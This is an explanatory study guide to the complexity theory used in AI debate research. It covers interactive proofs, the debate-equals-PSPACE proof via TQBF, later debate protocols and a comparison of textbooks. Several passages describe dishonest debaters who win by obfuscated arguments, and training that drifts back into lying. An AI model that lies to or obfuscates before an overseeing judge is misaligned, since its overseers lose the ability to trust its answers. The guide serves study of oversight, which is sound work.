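# Learning interactive proofs for AI debate research: textbooks, lecture notes, courses and order of study

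## Interactive proofs and the original debate theorem

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a weak, randomised verifier that a statement is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. It belongs to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them. Since 2018 some AI safety researchers have borrowed from it, because a person supervising an AI system more capable than they are is in roughly the verifier's position. One resulting proposal is debate, a proof system in which two competing provers argue for opposite answers before a weak judge.

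The theoretical papers on debate state their results as complexity theorems, but most newcomers to alignment research have never studied complexity theory. The usual textbooks are by Michael Sipser, by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak, by Oded Goldreich, and by Justin Thaler. Many universities also publish notes and recorded lectures. These sources cover different parts of the theory that the debate papers use.

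### Decision problems, proofs and verifiers

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a certain kind, such as "Is this number prime?" Textbooks call the set of inputs whose answer is yes a *language*, so deciding a language means answering the question correctly on every input.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For example, checking a list of n names for repeats by comparing every pair takes about n²/2 comparisons. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible" and write P for the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

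NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. The list is the proof, the person who supplies it is the prover, and the person who checks it is the verifier. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, because a bad list fails the check.

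Whether P equals NP is still an open problem. Fortnow believes they differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Some textbooks and lecture notes go further and assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly that deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment takes exponential time. That assumption is no longer safe to take for granted, because in October 2026 OpenAI said its models had disproved it, and independent researchers were examining the claim, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

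An NP proof is a single message. In an interactive proof, the verifier can toss coins and exchange messages with the prover. In a standard example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and a prover tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million. The first case illustrates completeness, which means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement with high probability. The second illustrates soundness, which means that no cheating prover can convince her of a false statement, except with small probability.

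Three more terms come up constantly in the debate papers.

- **PSPACE** is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input length, however long the computation takes. An example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the rules limit the number of moves. A program can explore every line of play while storing only the line it is currently on.
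- **NEXP** resembles NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. Take a network with 2ⁿ points, too large to write down, which a short program describes by computing whether any two given points are linked. Can three colours be assigned so that no linked points match? The proof is the full colouring, with 2ⁿ entries.
- **An oracle** is a black box that answers queries but whose workings cannot be inspected. A wine taster who will tell a verifier which of two glasses is better, and nothing else, is an oracle. Debate papers use oracles to model human judgement.

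Each of the classes P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP contains the one before it. NP lies inside PSPACE because a program can try every candidate proof, reusing the same memory each time. Complexity theorists have proved that NP is smaller than NEXP. They believe that NP is also smaller than PSPACE, but no one has proved even that P is smaller than PSPACE (Bun 2023, *Lecture Notes 7*, Boston University). Any claim that debate is "more powerful" than checking a proof depends on the belief that NP is smaller than PSPACE.

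### The proposal of Irving, Christiano and Amodei

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, brought this theory into alignment research. It proposes a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers a human cannot check. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train the agents by self-play, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go. After training, the system can answer without a debate. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

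"AI safety via debate" gives the informal example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration. If both play optimally, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

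To make this precise, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The table gives their results and the machine-learning method they matched to each complexity class. In the table, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

| Statements before the verdict | Condition for a yes | Complexity class | Machine-learning counterpart |
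|---|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| one | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| a fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The classes Σ₂P, Σ₃P and so on are levels of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which lies between NP and PSPACE. The second row is what the paper's abstract calls direct judging, in which one agent shows its work and the human checks it. This method can solve only problems in NP. The last row is the theorem that optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a debate of polynomially many steps and a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem.

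Counting primes shows how a debate can settle a large question with little judging. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 16. The true answer is six, but Alice says seven. She must split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she gives four and three. Bob knows that the upper half contains only two primes, 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice now has to divide three primes among the numbers 8 to 15, and she puts one in 8–11 and two in 12–15. Bob challenges 12–15, then 14–15, then 15 itself, which Alice has claimed is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. Four challenges are enough for sixteen numbers, and n challenges are enough for 2ⁿ. If Alice had given the true count, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won.

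Irving and colleagues note that counting problems of this kind fall in a class called #P. They write that #P is strictly smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved this.

### Proof through the formula game

Irving and colleagues prove their theorem in two sentences by citing Theorem 8.9 in the third edition of Sipser's textbook. That theorem concerns TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a formula with alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers is true. The formula's variables take only the values 0 (false) and 1 (true). TQBF is *complete* for PSPACE, meaning that it is in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any question in PSPACE into a TQBF formula with the same answer.

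In the debate, the judge first translates the question into a formula. Alice argues that the formula is true and chooses values for the "there exists" variables. Bob argues that it is false and chooses values for the "for all" variables. They choose in the order in which the quantifiers appear. Once every variable has a value, the judge substitutes the values and checks whether the formula holds. If it does, Alice wins.

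Sipser teaches the same game without mentioning AI. In his slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 19*, he states that the "there exists" player has a forced win exactly when the formula is true. "There exists x such that the rest is true" holds when Alice can choose an x that makes the rest true, and "for all y the rest is true" holds when Bob cannot choose a y that makes it false. Applying this to each variable in turn, from the last to the first, proves the claim.

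So the debate part of the proof nearly restates a definition, and the harder part is proving that TQBF is complete. Bun's notes do this with another game, which works like the prime-counting debate but with computation steps in place of numbers. Take any program that uses m bits of memory and answers yes or no. A snapshot of its memory takes about m bits to write down, so there are only about 2ᵐ snapshots, and a run that ends in yes is a path of at most about 2ᵐ steps from the starting snapshot to the accepting one. Alice claims that such a path exists. She names the snapshot halfway along it, Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice names the midpoint of that half. After about m rounds they are arguing over a single step of the program, which is easy to check. If the path exists, Alice names true midpoints and cannot lose. If it does not, at least one half has no path through it whatever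 midpoint she names, and Bob picks that half.

The last job is to write the game as a formula, and here there is a catch. Write Ψᵢ(C, C′) for the claim that a path of at most 2ⁱ steps leads from snapshot C to snapshot C′. The obvious definition is that some midpoint v satisfies both Ψᵢ₋₁(C, v) and Ψᵢ₋₁(v, C′). But this contains two copies of the smaller formula, each of which contains two copies of a smaller one, and the result is exponentially long. Bun uses one copy and lets a "for all" quantifier range over the two halves:

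Ψᵢ(C, C′) = ∃v ∀x,y: if (x = C and y = v) or (x = v and y = C′), then Ψᵢ₋₁(x, y).

Bob chooses which half to challenge by choosing x and y. Each level now adds only about m symbols, and the finished formula has length of order m².

This proves that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues claim only this in their theorem, although the heading above it reads DEBATE = PSPACE. Equality also requires that debate solve nothing outside PSPACE. The tree of all possible debates is exponentially large but only polynomially deep, so a program can search it in polynomial memory. It walks through one branch at a time, remembering the current transcript and which player wins so far at each level, and erases each branch before starting the next. Bun's algorithm for TQBF works this way and needs memory of order m times n for a formula of length m with n variables.

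The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover and a randomised verifier can also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Its proof is much harder than the debate proof and, unlike the debate proof, does not relativise, meaning that it can fail when all parties have access to an oracle.

### A worked example

Take the formula

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y differs from z).

Alice sets x, Bob sets y, and Alice sets z. The judge's check on each of the eight possible outcomes is as follows.

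| x | y | z | x or y | y differs from z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | Bob |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | false | true | Bob |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | true | true | Alice |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | true | false | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true | false | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | true | true | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true | false | Bob |

The formula is true even though Bob wins five of the eight rows, because Alice can win whatever he plays. She opens with x = 1, which guarantees the first condition, then sets z to the opposite of Bob's y, so the game ends at 1, 0, 1 or at 1, 1, 0. Opening with x = 0 loses because Bob replies y = 0 and the first condition fails. The judge never sees the full table and checks only the row that was played. This would still be a single row with 100 variables, when the table would have about 10³⁰ rows.

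Now move z in front of y:

∃x ∃z ∀y: (x or y) and (y differs from z).

The conditions and the eight rows are the same as before, but Alice must fix z before Bob moves. Bob sets y equal to z, so the second condition fails whatever x Alice chooses, and the formula is false. Slides from Boston University (2018) emphasise that the order of quantifiers matters and include a pair of two-variable formulas for practice. In a debate, the order of the quantifiers is the order of the turns, so changing who speaks last can change which answer wins.

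The second formula also shows how a debate can go wrong even when the judge makes no mistake. Suppose Alice plays x = 1 and z = 0, and Bob carelessly answers y = 1. Both conditions hold on that row, so the judge declares a false formula true.

### What the theorem assumes

Bob's slip is a failure of optimal play, and the theorem does not cover debates with such slips. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) formally requires that the prover arguing for the correct answer, whether yes or no, be able to force that verdict against any opponent. The soundness of a debate comes from an opponent who finds the flaw, rather than from the verifier's coin tosses as in an interactive proof with one prover.

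In the later sections of *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues acknowledge that real systems would fall short of this. They call the hope that nearly optimal play is nearly honest "far from a solid argument" and describe how training could go in circles. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

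Training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists, and the 2018 theorem assumes that both players already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and treats debate as a learning problem, in which the debaters discover the judge's rule from one verdict at a time. The paper constructs cases where adversarial debaters can never learn the right answers but cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. The 2018 theorem still holds, because it concerns what happens once the best strategies are in place, but on its own it is weak evidence for debate as a training method.

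No machine has the unlimited computing power that the theorem assumes. Lechner and colleagues think it unlikely that even a superhuman AI will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and expect its advantage to come mostly from what it has learned about the world. A commenter on an earlier post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), concluded that if nobody can build the optimal players, safety arguments about them do not apply to anything that anybody builds. Another commenter answered that results about the ideal case are still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges with infinite data gives some reason to trust it with finite data. Irving and colleagues present the complexity results only as analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Later work,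 beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), limits the debaters' running time.

The theorem also assumes that the judge is limited but makes no errors. People, however, are prone to *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because they already like its conclusion. The only experiment that Irving and colleagues report uses a fallible judge, an image classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, and the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. This result is encouraging, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and few real questions have evidence that debaters cannot lie about.

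Each wrong verdict from the judge may also cause the learner to make more than one mistake. Lechner and colleagues proved that for any constant d above 1, there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes under a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels, k wrong labels cause only about k mistakes plus a smaller term.

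Modelling a person as a polynomial-time algorithm is also odd because complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of the input, while a human judge can only put in a fixed amount of effort. One commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that he can solve small satisfiability puzzles by hand, although the general problem is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P.

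### Why machine-learning training does not cover this

A typical education in machine learning covers probability, optimisation and average performance over a distribution of data, but the 2018 theorem uses none of these. It is a worst-case result that holds for every input, and its central object is a string of alternating quantifiers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also proves correctness in the worst case rather than on average, and describes debate theory as formalised "in the language of computational complexity theory". The vocabulary can mislead too, because *completeness* of a proof system and *completeness* of TQBF for PSPACE are unrelated ideas that appear in the same papers.

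Hubinger's post illustrates the gap. He set out to classify a range of alignment proposals by the complexity class each one reaches, the kind of analysis that Irving and colleagues had started. He warned readers that he was not a complexity theorist. Because he was unsure how well he understood the complete problems for the various classes, he built his proofs directly on Turing machines, the step-by-step model of a computer that underlies the definitions, and he suspected that many of the proofs were uglier than necessary. A student who knows that TQBF is complete for PSPACE can start from the formula instead of a Turing machine.

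## What each debate paper expects its reader to know

A reader who knows alternating quantifiers and TQBF can follow the 2018 theorem. The later papers change what the debaters can compute, what the judge may ask and who must keep a secret. Each change requires the reader to know another part of complexity theory, and sometimes cryptography or learning theory.

### Cross-examination and efficient debaters

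In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* defines it as letting the debaters and the judge question separate copies of either debater. The copies cannot communicate, and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. This is easy to do with language models, because a copy is the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. With unbounded debaters, cross-examination allows debate to decide all problems in NEXP, rather than only those in PSPACE.

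The three-colouring problem from the previous section shows where the extra power comes from. Alice claims that three colours are enough for a network of 2ⁿ points, and Bob names two linked points he thinks she coloured alike. If Alice hears both names, she can invent two different colours. But if the judge asks one copy of Alice about the first point and another copy about the second, neither copy knows which link is in dispute, so both must answer from a colouring fixed in advance. If no valid colouring exists, every colouring has a link between two points of the same colour, which Bob can name. To follow the result, a reader needs the definition of NEXP and some familiarity with multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions several provers separately.

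Both of these theorems give the debaters unlimited time. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras asked what debate can do when the honest debater must run in polynomial time and the judge must run much faster still, while the dishonest debater remains unbounded. Their simplest theorem with cross-examination covers any T-step computation that consults human judgement. The honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. A companion theorem doesn't need cross-examination, but the judge's time grows with the memory the computation uses. Its protocol is the midpoint game from the proof that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, so readers who have followed that proof already know it.

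People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the main theorem of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses an oracle that answers yes with some probability. The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this probability.

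The judge needs on the order of K² human judgements, where K measures how far small changes in the oracle's probabilities can move the probability of the final answer. A program that makes one oracle query and returns the answer has K of about 1. A program that outputs yes only if T separate answers are all yes has K of about T, because lowering each answer's chance of being yes from 1 to 1 − δ lowers the final chance by about Tδ. The protocol therefore saves work only when K is well below the square root of T.

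Readers also need to be comfortable with O-notation, because a "constant" number of judgements can still be large. In the published protocol the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d = 150K, which is about 20 million judgements when K = 1. The computer-checked Lean version of the theorem uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras advise readers to trust the Lean constants where the two versions disagree.

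In the last two theorems, Alice first proposes a solution and then defends it. Both use the classes NP and MA with an oracle. MA is like NP, except that the checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error.

A reader of the whole paper therefore needs to know Turing machines with oracles, NP and MA, the transcript of a computation, completeness and soundness as probabilities, and elementary bounds on sampling error. The paper cites IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem (which lets a verifier check a suitably encoded proof by reading three bits of it), but doesn't use them because neither result relativises.

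### Flaws that nobody can find

A drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice must write out her entire argument. A recursive debate, such as the prime-counting example, expands only the disputed branch. But when the debaters have limited computing power, recursive debate is vulnerable to what Barnes in 2020 called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose that x is the product of two very large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers below x into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Using Miller–Rabin, a fast primality test, both debaters learn that x is not prime, so they know that one of her claims about the ranges is false. But the test does not reveal the factors. Bob cannot say which claim is false without factoring x, and no polynomial-time algorithm for factoring is known, so Alice wins the debate even though x is not prime.

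In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice still splits the question into subclaims, but Bob now only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she cannot reliably show that his probabilities are wrong.

The main theorem has two halves, for a question that splits into q subclaims at each of d levels.

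- **Completeness.** Suppose that Alice can answer every subclaim and that her argument is *stable*, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Then on nearly all inputs she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, where ρ measures the stability and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy that Alice might use, some Bob with a limited amount of extra computation holds her average payoff to her probability of being right divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. This holds even if her argument is unstable.

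A second theorem applies these bounds to training. It uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then gives the best reply. If Alice commits first and the conditions of the completeness half hold on nearly all inputs, then in every such equilibrium she answers correctly on nearly all inputs.

Bob's extra computation is modest only when q, the number of subclaims per level, is small, because the amount of computation he does contains the factor q·2^(3q). This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

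This paper is the most demanding of the debate papers for a reader who knows only complexity theory. The problem class is the intersection of NTIME and coNTIME with an oracle, which contains questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that can be checked in a stated time with the oracle's help. The theorem measures Bob's work by the size of a *Boolean circuit*, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The soundness proof constructs Bob's probabilities with online gradient descent, a method from online learning, and uses the definition of outcome indistinguishability to show that Alice cannot tell them from the truth.

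Readers should also check which version they have. The first preprint, from 2025, had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and helped correct it. The July 2026 version uses the marginal probability of each subclaim instead.

### Counting what the judge has to read

The next two papers belong largely to *query complexity*, which studies how many bits of its input an algorithm must read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to unbounded debaters and asked how many bits the judge must read from the input and the transcript together. Their main theorem is that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an advice string of polynomial length that may depend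 only on the input's length.

The proof uses a protocol for circuits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits, which are the output Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the pointer is 20 bits long and the judge reads 23 bits in all. To cover all of PSPACE/poly, the proof starts from an ordinary debate and treats its judge as the circuit. Alice simulates the judge gate by gate, and a new judge checks one gate of the simulation.

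Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a query bound of three plus the logarithm of the size of the old judge's circuit. If that circuit has n³ gates, the bound for an input of a million bits is about 63 queries, still a tiny fraction of the input. They conclude that such an input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is log n by itself.

Two details of the text may confuse a newcomer. It calls the gate-checking protocol "cross-examination", although the protocol involves no separate copies of the debaters. One sentence in the definitions also gives the input only to the verifier, but the proofs need both provers to see it.

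The main theorem requires circuits, advice strings and *decision trees*, which describe an algorithm by the bit it reads next after each possible answer. The other results need more:

- Karchmer–Wigderson games, which relate the depth of a circuit to the number of bits that two players must exchange.
- Yao's principle, which derives limits on randomised algorithms from the performance of deterministic ones on random inputs.
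- Newman's theorem, which here replaces a randomised judge with a majority vote among a limited number of deterministic ones.

Only the section on randomised judges uses the last two, and it concludes that randomness barely helps, so readers can skip it on a first reading. The model has no oracles. The paper lists the resources needed to consult human values as an open problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, brings back the oracle and covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds, and the debate continues on that subclaim. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins. If her original answer is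 wrong, one run of the protocol catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is now the limit on how sensitive her argument may be.

A matching theorem shows that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, any checker must ask the oracle on the order of ρᵈ questions. For example, when Alice appeals to a majority of 99 published papers and two thirds of them support her, ρ is about 4. With three such levels, ρᵈ is 64, while a complete check would cover 99³ subclaims, or nearly a million.

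The mathematics in this paper is less demanding than in the prover-estimator paper. Its measure of sensitivity, *fractional block sensitivity*, is the solution of a linear program, and Bob's odds come from the dual, so a reader needs linear-programming duality. The proof that Bob catches a lie is a short induction on the levels of the debate. The paper uses no online learning or Stackelberg equilibrium, because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Although it came later, this paper is the easier of the two to read first.

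### Keeping the evidence secret

All of these protocols let the judge see any evidence the debaters bring up, which is a problem when the evidence is confidential. An employer may need to know whether an AI system was right to call someone fit to work at heights, but should not see that person's medical records. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether a verifier can check such a claim without learning the confidential information behind it.

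Their first theorem is that in general it cannot, even if the verifier may take as long as the original computation or somewhat longer. The theorem covers arguments, meaning proof systems that are sound only against provers with limited computing power. It rules out zero knowledge, in which the verifier learns only that the claim is true, and even *witness hiding*, a weaker guarantee that the verifier cannot recover a complete secret that would pass the check.

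The proof needs little background. It uses a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, where each row has an m-bit label. The prover claims to know the label of an all-zero row, and that label is the secret. When m is large, about 37% of these tables have no such row. A cheating prover can then choose any row, pretend that it is all zeros and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. The verifier can detect this only by looking at that row, which requires knowing its label. A verifier that catches cheats must therefore also look up the row when the prover is honest, and so it learns the secret.

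Chiesa and colleagues extend this to debate in a few lines. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge together act as a single verifier, and the first theorem applies to that verifier. Adding a second debater reduces the work of checking without making it private.

The second theorem gets around the first by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. The prover can then show in zero knowledge that it holds properly signed answers supporting the claim, so the verifier never has to repeat the questions. The construction assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist, and everyone must trust whoever holds the signing key.

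A reader of this paper needs a course in cryptography more than one in complexity. The impossibility result requires familiarity with random oracles and the definitions of arguments, zero knowledge and witness hiding. The construction also requires hash functions, digital signatures, the encoded proofs of the PCP theorem, vector commitments and *arguments of knowledge*, which guarantee that a prover can convince the verifier only if it has the secret.

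### Papers with a single prover

Another group of papers has no opponent. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, 2024) introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), soundness has its usual meaning in this work, but completeness only has to hold over a distribution of inputs. Readers need to know the standard definition of an interactive proof, and anyone who wants to apply the method needs an existing interactive proof for their task.

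Self-proving models learn to convince a fixed verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), the verifier learns too. The paper defines a game between a prover and a verifier, both neural networks. Its central theorem is that a pair of strategies forms a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. One extension adds a second prover, isolated from the first, and another adds zero knowledge. The paper also lists the complexity class that each protocol reaches: NP for a single message from one prover, PSPACE for a longer exchange and NEXP for two isolated provers.

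In one experiment, GPT-4o played the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. The longer exchanges, with one prover or two, raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that, when applied to machine-learning systems, the methods are not as strong as the complexity results. Readers need to know the definitions of interactive proofs and zero knowledge, equilibria from game theory, and the difference between average and worst-case loss. They can accept IP = PSPACE, which the paper cites as a known fact, without its proof.

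*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) build new single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle. In the rewinding paper, the verifier may return the prover to an earlier state and question it again.

### The papers compared

In the table, "part" means that a concept appears only in a secondary theorem, one step of a protocol or an appendix. "Separate provers" are provers, or copies of one prover, that cannot see each other's messages, so two debaters who share a transcript do not count. "Query complexity" means the theory, such as decision trees and sensitivity, and not just counting queries, which nearly all the recent papers do.

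| Paper | Alternation | Oracle machines | Circuits | Separate provers | Sum-check and polynomials | Arguments | Zero knowledge | Query complexity | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | part | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover-estimator debate | – | yes | yes | part | – | – | – | part | yes |
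| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debate query complexity | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Li and colleagues | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Chiesa and colleagues | – | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | – | – | – | part | – | – | part | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Guan and colleagues | – | yes | yes | part | yes | – | – | – | – |

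Oracle machines are the most common prerequisite, appearing in six of the nine papers. Circuits and separate provers come next, with four papers each. Online learning appears in only one, although the learnability paper by Lechner and colleagues, which is not in the table, also depends on it. Several narrower tools also appear in only one paper each, including linear-programming duality, digital signatures and Karchmer–Wigderson games.

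Most of these papers use a technique that the columns leave out, which is to write out a computation step by step so that someone can check a single step. It appears in doubly-efficient debate, in the gate-checking protocol and at the bottom level of the standard decomposition in prover-estimator debate, and both 2026 single-prover protocols use a version of it. The proof that satisfiability is NP-complete, which is standard in a first complexity course, uses the same technique, so a student who has worked through it will find all of these protocols easier to learn.

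Alternation matters less than the 2018 paper might suggest, but it is the word to look for in a textbook's index. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the complexity theory of debate back to *Alternation*, a 1981 paper by Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer, which used different terminology.

The column for sum-check and polynomials is empty for every debate paper. This algebra is behind IP = PSPACE and fills much of the textbook treatment of interactive proofs, but a reader who cares only about debate can put it off. The 2026 single-prover papers do require it, although much of it appears there inside existing theorems. For example, Chen and colleagues use a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that is built on sum-check, and one of their own results requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. Guan and colleagues use polynomials and error-correcting codes to encode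 the record of a computation.

The split exists because a verifier facing a single prover has no opponent to find the flaw and must rely on random checks, which would usually miss one wrong bit in a long computation. Encoding the computation as low-degree polynomials makes the error easier to detect, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point of a large enough field. A single wrong bit therefore changes the encoding at almost every point the verifier might check.

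## Comparing the textbooks

Of the four standard textbooks, only Thaler's leaves out alternation. Other books omit other topics; Sipser's, for example, doesn't cover probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which a verifier checks by reading a few randomly chosen parts of them.

The table compares the books' coverage of the topics that the debate papers use. Chapter numbers refer to Sipser's third edition, Arora and Barak's free January 2007 draft, and Thaler's 2022 published edition.

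| | Sipser | Arora and Barak | Goldreich | Thaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2013 (third edition) | 2009 | 2008 | 2022 |
| Intended reader | undergraduates | beginning graduate students | advanced undergraduates and graduate students | students and engineers of cryptographic proofs |
| Prerequisites | some discrete mathematics, which the opening chapter reviews | ease with proofs and basic probability | ease with proofs and basic probability | probability, algorithms and a little algebra |
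| Free draft | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Exercises | short exercises and harder problems in every chapter | more than 300 | in nearly every chapter | in some chapters |
| Solutions | a selection, in the book | hints for some | hints for many | none |
| Space complexity | Chapter 8 | a chapter | a chapter | – |
| Alternation | a section near the end | a chapter, with the polynomial hierarchy | a section on the polynomial hierarchy | – |
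| Oracles | a section on relativisation | part of the chapter on diagonalisation | oracle machines, in the preliminaries | random oracles only |
| Interactive proofs | a section near the end | Chapter 8 | part of a chapter on probabilistic proof systems | Chapters 3 and 4 |
| PCPs | – | an introductory chapter and a later one with proofs | part of the same chapter as interactive proofs | Chapter 9 |

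### What each book is for

Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* is the easiest of the four. Part 1 covers automata, Part 2 covers problems that no computer can solve, and Part 3 covers complexity. A reader of the debate papers needs Part 3 and the chapter on Turing machines that opens Part 2. Part 3 contains Theorem 8.9, which Irving and colleagues cite for the PSPACE-completeness of TQBF, and introduces circuits, oracles and interactive proofs. The printed solutions make the book especially useful to people studying alone, who otherwise have no easy way to find errors in their proofs.

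Sipser's book does not cover multi-prover proofs, arguments or zero knowledge. Its index uses "PCP" for the Post Correspondence Problem, an undecidable problem about matching dominoes, rather than for probabilistically checkable proofs.

Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach* covers far more topics. Besides those in the table, it has chapters on circuits, decision trees, communication complexity, cryptography and quantum computing. It is the only one of the four with a full chapter on decision trees, which the papers on the judge's query count rely on.

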